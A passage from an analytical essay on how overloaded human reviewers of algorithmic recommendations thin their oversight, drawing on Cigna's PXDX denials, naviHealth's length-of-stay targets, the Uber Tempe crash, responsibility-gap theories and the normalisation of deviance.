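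| Per item | If an error costs £5,000 | If an error costs £200 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the extra errors caught | £60 | £2.40 |
| Cost of the extra labour | £6 | £6 |
| Net result of checking carefully | £54 gained | £3.60 lost |

Quick approval is efficient if an error costs the organisation less than £500 and harmful if it costs more. Either way, it counts as thinning if the employer used to check carefully, because the detection rate falls from 80% to 20% while each item still gets a signature. When an error costs £200, thinning is a sensible decision, but a record that implies a full check would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

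The break-even point also depends on how often the AI makes errors. If 0.2% of outputs contained an error, careful checking would just pay for itself at £5,000 per error. With fewer errors, quick approval would be the better choice. When the cost of a mistake varies between items, an employer can do better than either policy by carefully checking only the items where a mistake would be expensive.

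A reviewer on piece rates hurries in all of these cases, even in queues where the employer wants care. At £1.50 per item, someone who quickly approves 30 items an hour earns £45, while someone who carefully checks six earns £9. Errors do not reduce the reviewer's pay, however serious they are.

The employer's calculation can also omit costs that fall on patients. Suppose each error costs a patient £5,000, but only 5% of affected patients complain and recover the money from the employer. The employer then expects to pay £250 per error, which is below the break-even point, so quick approval saves it money while doing far more damage than the careful check would have cost.

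### When disagreeing takes more work

Reviewers on a fixed salary with no target can still have a reason to approve. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes three minutes of writing, a reviewer with doubts about 30 items can spend an hour and a half rejecting them or approve them all in under a minute.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration action its officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International found from official disclosures that IPIC's recommendations concern EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and deportations, and that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The group argues that this pushes officials towards accepting. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that IPIC only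 makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025, Computer Weekly reported.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The lack of a target removes one kind of pressure, but explaining a rejection still takes time. The written reasons may also be useful, because they can help the department find faults in the tool. Only a detection rate could show whether the extra work leads officials to accept bad recommendations.

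Poland's job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based partly on a computer-based interview with fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Each item of data earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, and the total decided what help the person could apply for. About a third of people fell into the third category, which reduced their chances of getting help.

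Clerks could change the category but rarely did; the rate usually quoted is under 1%. They probably had reasons other than trust in the system, such as the workloads and pressure from managers that the EDPS described. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that it should change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, so a clerk who accepted a wrong category was less likely to hear about it. Some clerks may also have thought the categories made too little difference to be worth correcting.

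Either approving or denying a request can be the quicker answer. In Kerr's insurance company, paying was quicker. Day and another former medical director at Cigna said that denying was quicker there, because a nurse had already written wording for the doctor to paste in. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that approving everything would be far quicker, since a denial can require more clinical review, a letter and a telephone call. An outsider can't tell which is quicker from the rules alone, and would have to measure how long reviewers take to give each answer in practice.

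### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PXDX, which checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is, the software pays the claim; otherwise, a doctor signs the denial. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about 10 seconds. Every month, the doctors received a spreadsheet showing how many they had cleared.

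At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At four minutes each, the time Cigna allotted for a prior authorisation, they would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy some 60 doctors full time for the two months. Prior authorisations are harder cases, so this is a rough estimate of the time real reviews would have taken, and it may be too high.

Cigna wanted the system because denying a claim in the usual way was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that it could cost a few hundred dollars, so for small claims it was cheaper to pay. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had until then covered without review. It estimated that PXDX would deny 17,800 claims for the test a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A conventional review would have cost more than that, so the denials were worth making only because the doctor spent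 almost no time on them.

Nobody had been reviewing claims for this test before PXDX, which introduced both denials and the formal review that many states require before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Cigna also had little reason to expect people to challenge mistaken denials, since one company document estimated that only 5% would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test.

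In a published rebuttal, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the resulting denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment, and a doctor's office can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that its clients receive the savings, that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the process involves no AI or algorithms. In its court answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

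Some of these points limit the harm that a wrong denial could do, but the 94% figure doesn't show how doctors handled the other 6%. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The best defence of the 1.2 seconds would be that the code-matching rule is nearly always right, so opening the file would add little. ProPublica's figures don't show how many denials were wrong. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people, members appealed about one in five prior-authorisation denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a later ProPublica report. But those decisions went through a different process, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

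The courts have yet to decide whether PXDX was lawful. A judge has dismissed some of the claims in a California class action that began in 2023. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed on 24 August, shows that they were still questioning witnesses after Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their brief for class certification by 29 October 2026 and finish the written arguments on it in March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

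### Targets for agreeing with an algorithm

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million others and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. Case managers then gather the records and decide whether to press for more time or recommend that the insurer stop paying. A doctor at the company makes the final decision.

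Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing the case managers' goals. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023, naviHealth narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all of a manager's patients. If the algorithm projected 100 days for ten people, they could stay for just under 101 days in total.

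This target rewards case managers for agreeing with the algorithm and penalises overrides. A case manager who gets three extra days for one of those ten patients misses the target unless another patient goes home early. A low override rate would then be a sign of compliance, and senior managers could learn almost nothing from it about whether the predictions were right. The workload added to the pressure. One case manager, who had 27 patients and 40 in a recent busy week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Amber Lynch, another case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines.

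UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees an incentive to do so. It said that medical directors make the decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson added that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If someone missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons. An aggregate target allows some long stays, but a manager still has to offset them with shorter ones, and the three former employees who spoke to STAT said that supervisors concentrated on the number. Their accounts and the documents establish that the incentive existed, but do not show how many decisions it changed. Separating reviewers from those who gain by a particular answer would remove part of the incentive.

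Denials rose after naviHealth took over this work for UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The length-of-stay target can't by itself explain these refusals, because they were decisions about admission. The staff did not establish how much of the increase came from predictive technology and how much from human discretion. In July 2026, the subcommittee wrote to UnitedHealthcare again (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). Insurers had claimed that they were reducing the burden of prior authorisation, and the letter cited newer reports by federal inspectors in response.

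The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict in 2023. A judge later let two breach-of-contract claims go ahead, while the company maintained that its medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) urged the court to refuse.

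### Pressure without a quota

Abolishing targets would not necessarily give reviewers more time, because people also speed up on their own. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work on site two days a week and carried out about 40 interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Their main finding was that employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked (*Harvard Business Review*, quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken*, 2026).

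Some of this extra work was supervision. Ranganathan and Ye, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describe people writing code by hand while AI generated another version, running several agents at once, and reviving old tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Somebody had to check each new thread of work. These people had no quota for approvals, but they filled the time AI saved with more AI output, which divided their attention further.

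The research was still in progress and covered a single company, and technology workers may be unusually keen to take on more work. Ranganathan and Ye studied workload, so their findings don't show whether people caught fewer errors. The second premise of the argument about thinning oversight is that organisations reward people for getting through the volume. The findings suggest that the pressure can also come from other sources.

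### The case for speed

Slow reviews also harm people. Brian Moore, a doctor in North Carolina, told Ross and Herman about a stroke patient who waited 10 days to move to a rehabilitation hospital. Cigna rightly says that requests for prior authorisation are often urgent.

Including delay changes the result of the cost example. If 100 people are waiting in the queue, an extra 8 minutes on one case makes each of them wait 8 minutes longer, or about 13 hours in total. If an hour's wait costs each person £5, the careful check costs about £67 in delay and £6 in labour, which is more than the £60 it saves when an error costs £5,000. With ten people waiting, the delay costs less than £7 and the careful check is clearly worth it. Whether to check every case thoroughly can therefore depend on the length of the queue.

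In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) defended the practice that Kerr had called a folly. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sophisticated way to do it. An insurer that rewarded only accuracy might get excellent decisions too late to help anyone. The flat wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has a similar weakness, since it relies on people working hard enough without a bonus. If one doctor closes half as many cases as the others, a manager can't tell from the count whether that doctor is careful or just slow. Cigna said it might use its dashboard to discuss such outliers, which would be reasonable if it had also measured quality.

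Tools that speed up reviews can also improve decisions. In 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee heard that software pointing reviewers to relevant evidence had cut 6 to 10 minutes from each prior-authorisation review. In tests of another tool, which approved some requests automatically and sent others to staff, reviews were faster and denials increased. According to the committee's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence the original reviewers had missed. If that is correct, reviewers became both faster and better at catching requests they should refuse. That explanation doesn't show how many of the new denials were mistakes.

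The argument from delay supports quick approvals better than quick denials. An approval ends the patient's wait, but a wrongful denial starts a longer one. An executive at a New York hospice and palliative care hospital told STAT that this wait can last up to two and a half years. Quick approvals also have drawbacks, because some of the care is unnecessary and a few treatments do harm. Still, an insurer that wants to spare patients a wait could automate the clear approvals and have its doctors focus on the cases it is about to refuse. Cigna's system automated the clear approvals, but its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

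Employers also partly control the length of the queue. The Senate staff found that between 2019 and 2022, CVS, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, increased the number of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) that needed prior authorisation by 57.5%, while its enrolment grew by roughly 40%. CVS had considered reducing the overall number of prior authorisations, which would have shortened patients' waits without making reviewers work faster. According to a March 2022 presentation, the company set the plan aside because it would lose too much in savings.

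## Formal responsibility without the means to carry it

Employers decide how many cases a reviewer must handle and how quickly, but the reviewer's name goes on each decision. If a decision harms someone, the reviewer is easy to identify but may not deserve the blame, because people can be formally responsible for things they had no real chance to prevent. Writers on technology and government have described several versions of this problem, which are easy to confuse.

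### Four concepts

Suppose a reviewer at a health insurer has to approve or reject 200 AI recommendations in a seven-hour day. The AI wrongly recommends refusing a scan, the reviewer approves the refusal, and a patient's cancer goes undiagnosed for another three months.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between suitable alternatives. A machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns their house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither the manufacturer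 nor the user can predict what it will do, so neither has the control that responsibility requires. In the insurance example, the serious harm to the patient would be a responsibility gap if the AI had changed in a way nobody could have foreseen, everyone had taken reasonable care, and even a careful reading of the file would not have revealed the mistake.

Matthias rejected the idea of having a human expert verify each output, using the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every such machine, Matthias argued, nobody would need the machine. This is too strong, because checking an answer can take much less time than producing it. But when a proper check takes nearly as long as the work itself, an employer who wants the savings has a reason to appoint a reviewer without giving them enough time.

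In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. At the insurer, an engineer may have trained the AI on outdated guidelines, a manager may have skipped a test, and an executive may have tripled the number of cases per reviewer. All three would have done something wrong, but each could blame the others.

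Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines who gets blamed in practice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system. The insurer creates one if it announces that a reviewer approved the refusal and then dismisses the reviewer. The patient's injury is the same as in the responsibility gap, where nobody deserved the blame, but here the reviewer takes blame that belongs mainly to the people who set the workload.

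Unmanageable responsibility is a formal duty that its holder lacks the time, information or authority to carry out. The reviewer has such a duty from the first morning with 200 cases, even if nothing ever goes wrong. The other three concepts are mostly useful after a harm, when people argue about who caused it, but an employer can look for unmanageable responsibility in advance. It does not always lead to a moral crumple zone, because the AI might make no serious errors or the insurer might accept the blame itself.

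### More than one kind of gap

Responsibility can also mean more than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish:

- a culpability gap, when nobody deserves blame for a harm, which is the problem Matthias described;
- a moral accountability gap, when people can't explain their decisions to one another, such as a doctor who can't tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its conclusion;
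- a public accountability gap, when a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor won't disclose how its software works;
- an active responsibility gap, when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

The active responsibility gap comes closest to unmanageable responsibility. One example is military personnel who know that international law limits how they may use an AI weapon, but who use it illegally because they have too little training or can't resist pressure from their superiors. Better training might help them, but it would not help a well-trained and conscientious reviewer who has too many cases.

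Some responsibility gaps may be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this if the risk is as low as engineers can feasibly make it, so perhaps it should tolerate the same from AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are unavoidable, but reply that bridge engineering has settled standards of care, and that the dispute is over whether anyone can set similar standards for AI. They also argue that responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning, for example in a large bureaucracy.

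### Matching responsibility to means

Drawing on research on automated vehicles, Flemisch and colleagues (2012) argue in *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* that designers should keep four things consistent: ability (the skill and means to do a task), authority (what someone is allowed to do), control (their actual influence on events) and responsibility (what they have to answer for). If people have to answer for more than they are able to do or allowed to decide, the design is at fault.

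Suppose a proper check of an insurance case takes seven minutes, and the software sends out all remaining decisions at the end of the day.

| | The reviewer with 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Ability | Can check 60 cases properly in seven hours |
| Authority | May reject any recommendation, but may not pause the system or shorten the queue |
| Control | Can stop a wrong refusal in any case they reach in time |
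| Responsibility | Signs all 200 |

Checking all 200 cases would take more than 23 hours, so the reviewer fails the test by a wide margin. The employer could hire three more reviewers, or it could make this one responsible for the 60 riskiest cases and take responsibility for the other 140 itself. This assumes that each check takes seven minutes. If two minutes were enough to find a serious error, one person could check all 200, so the employer needs to find out how long a real check takes.

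The test also has a loophole, because an employer could pass it by declaring that nobody is responsible for the other 140 cases. That would be fair to the reviewer but would not help the patients.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from well-known accidents. On 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a blocked pipe. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

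Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the blockages had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot stopped working. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators included system feedback and training among the causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors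 could ice up and had begun to replace them.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, but she objects that coverage of those mistakes hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. She also gives a counterexample, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s called the Therac-25. A software error caused it to deliver massive overdoses while its display indicated that the patient had received nothing, so the technicians couldn't have known. By the time the story became public, inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. She chose these cases to explain the concept, so they don't show how often operators take blame they don't deserve.

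### The Tempe crash

Elish also discussed Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, relying on preliminary findings. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB determines causes and does not assign blame.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

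The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
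| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software neither braked for the hazard nor warned the driver. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Without any action by the driver, its braking system avoided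 the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard, or whose presence might have reminded the driver to keep watching.

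A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

Accounts differ on what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that it was her personal phone. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data did not support this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In all of these accounts, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver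 would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber prohibited drivers from using phones. *I'm the Operator*, True Story Award's profile of Vasquez, describes a poster in the company's garage that warned against it. But supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings that would have revealed violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

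The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency (the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works). It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

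Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so Yavapai County took over the charging decision. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why, and returned the case for further review. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

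### What the concepts explain about Tempe

Matthias's responsibility gap explains very little about the Uber crash. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its drivers to prepare for jaywalkers, so it could have foreseen the danger. The software behaved as people had designed it to, and several people had enough control to prevent the crash.

The problem of many hands fits Uber better. The company disabled Volvo's braking, added the pause, removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched. Each decision might have been defensible if the other protections had stayed in place. When work is divided this way, it is hard to identify one manager who caused the death, though Polk's letter doesn't show whether that influenced the decision on charges.

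The moral crumple zone describes the outcome well, since Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. But the concept applies to people with limited control, and Vasquez had a good deal of control. She could brake or steer at any moment, and she had training for this kind of emergency. She was partly at fault, so the injustice was that prosecutors left out others who were also at fault, not that they blamed the wrong person.

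Unmanageable responsibility describes Vasquez's job better than it describes what she did that night. At any given moment, she passes the test that Flemisch and colleagues propose, because she had the ability, authority and control to stop the car. Over a whole shift, she probably fails it. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break. Few people could stay alert under those conditions, and if her mind had wandered in the third hour, it would have been unfair to blame her. But she could have put her phone away. It was already streaming a show when the car reached the public road, about 39 minutes before the crash, so fatigue from hours of monitoring can't explain the distraction.

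Visual Expert, a critical analysis of the crash, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then concluding that the supervisor had caused the crash. The two findings seem compatible to me only in that a person can still be at fault for a predictable lapse. When a lapse is predictable, an employer who could have planned for it bears more responsibility.

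Uber's changes after the crash show what such planning can involve. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reports Elish's related proposal that regulators consider whether the safety driver's role is reasonable in the first place.

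### Does accountability make people check?

Employers may hold reviewers responsible in the hope of making them more careful. Experiments suggest that this can work, depending on the kind of accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychological research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think harder and more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and asks how they reached the decision, instead of judging only the result. People who know the audience's views tend to agree with them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

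Blame after an accident meets few of these conditions, because it comes when the reviewer has already signed and everyone knows the result. naviHealth's length-of-stay target had a different defect, because the company's case managers knew in advance which answer their supervisors preferred.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested how accountability affected people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice, which participants could detect by checking other instruments. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

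The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling them they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

When accountability helps, it seems to be because people look at more of the evidence, which takes time. The reviewer with 200 cases has seven hours to do 23 hours of checking, and couldn't finish it even with more motivation. They might check a few cases thoroughly and guess the rest, or give whichever answer is easiest to defend. This is an inference, because these experiments did not test accountability under such a workload. It suggests that employers should give reviewers the time and information they need before holding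 them responsible for accuracy.

Legal liability can also give a supervisor a reason to favour one answer over another. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards the radiologist who had disagreed with it.

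A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they look wrong. If a radiologist dismisses 50 warnings and is right about 49, those 49 patients avoid unnecessary follow-up, but the one mistake could lead to a lawsuit in which the AI's warning is evidence against the radiologist. Accepting all 50 would be legally safer for the radiologist but worse for most of the patients. The experiment measured reactions to short written cases, so it doesn't show how real juries decide or whether radiologists defer more to the AI.

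### Blame for an impossible duty

The moral argument for excusing an overloaded reviewer rests on an old principle in ethics, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible:

1. It is fair to blame someone for failing to do something only if they had a fair chance to do it.
2. The reviewer had no fair chance to check all 200 cases properly.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to blame the reviewer for failing to check them all.

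This principle does not excuse every failure. The reviewer could have checked 60 cases, so it may be fair to blame them for checking none, or for picking the 60 easiest. It also does not protect people who caused their own inability to act. One second before the impact, Vasquez could no longer prevent the crash, but only because she had spent the previous five seconds looking down.

Whether a reviewer accepted responsibility by taking the job depends partly on how much control they had. Matthias argues that people who operate a machine as the manual specifies signal that they accept responsibility for what it does. This holds because following the manual gives them control. A reviewer who took the job at 60 cases a day, and whose employer later raised the number to 200, has not accepted responsibility in that sense. A reviewer who knew about the workload and took the job for a higher salary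 has a weaker excuse, because they helped create a record that patients would rely on.

A stronger reply is that the reviewer had a duty they could carry out, which was to refuse to sign or to tell a manager. It takes a minute to write an email explaining that 140 of the day's cases had no proper check. A reviewer who signs for months without saying anything shares the blame for a misleading record, though not necessarily for each error in it. How much blame depends partly on what happens to people who speak up. An employer that responds by telling them to work faster, as Debby Day said Cigna did, has little reason to blame its reviewers for keeping quiet.

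Another reply is that the reviewer can be held responsible without carrying the whole burden, because the employer can share the liability. Patients could then claim compensation without proving that an individual reviewer was careless, and the employer would have a reason to consider the cost of errors when it sets the workload. Some statutes already place duties directly on employers. But sharing the cost does not settle who deserves the blame. Uber compensated Herzberg's family, and Vasquez still faced the criminal charge alone. An employer that pays for its errors may also keep a nominal reviewer to protect itself against larger claims, and that reviewer's duty would be no more manageable than before.

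## How reduced scrutiny becomes normal practice

A reviewer with 200 cases a day can't check them properly even on the first day. Other reviewers start with enough time and do careful work, but check a little less each month until a quick look is normal. Safety researchers were trying to explain this kind of gradual decline long before AI agents existed. Four of their accounts are especially useful here, and they differ on what changes.

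### Challenger and the moving standard

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed and let hot gas through. For years, NASA had been finding O-ring damage after flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident portrayed managers as having broken the agency's own rules to keep to the schedule.

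In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) says she started from the same assumption but abandoned it after about a year, when she learned from NASA's documents that the actions thought to be violations had followed the rules. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

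Vaughan called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a standard because no harm has followed. At NASA it was a cycle:

1. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger.
2. They recorded the problem officially.
3. They analysed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again, and its safe return became a precedent for the next decision.

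Each time engineers found new O-ring damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, so the limit on what was acceptable rose even though everybody followed the procedure. Managers had not overruled the engineers in these earlier decisions. The engineers who opposed Challenger's final launch had written the risk assessments that justified flying with damaged O-rings.

The warnings were also hard to interpret. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes engineers adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Some flights had damage and the next few had none. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine. A booster manager told Vaughan that faulty parachutes took up far more time than the O-rings, because a booster that sank cost money and an eroded O-ring didn't. Senior officials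 saw little of the engineers' doubt, because day-long arguments at the lowest level of NASA's flight review had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

Something similar could happen in a claims office. A reviewer skips the attachments on routine claims, nobody complains, and the team eventually changes its guidance so that reviewers don't have to read them. An auditor who compares the reviewers' work with the guidance will find nothing wrong.

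### Pressure towards the safety boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the organisation out of business, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers push work away from the financial boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the workload boundary by saving effort. Both pressures move work towards the accident boundary. This can happen without anyone deciding to be unsafe, because people constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save time or money.

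People who reduce their scrutiny often can't see how close they are to the limit of safe operation. Hazardous workplaces usually have several defences, so weakening one has no visible effect. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and a later audit independently catches 80% of the rest, so that 4% get through. If the reviewer's detection rate falls to 20%, 16% get through. If the auditors' rate also falls to 20% because they trust the reviewer, 64% get through. How much the reviewer can safely relax therefore depends on how thoroughly auditors in another department check.

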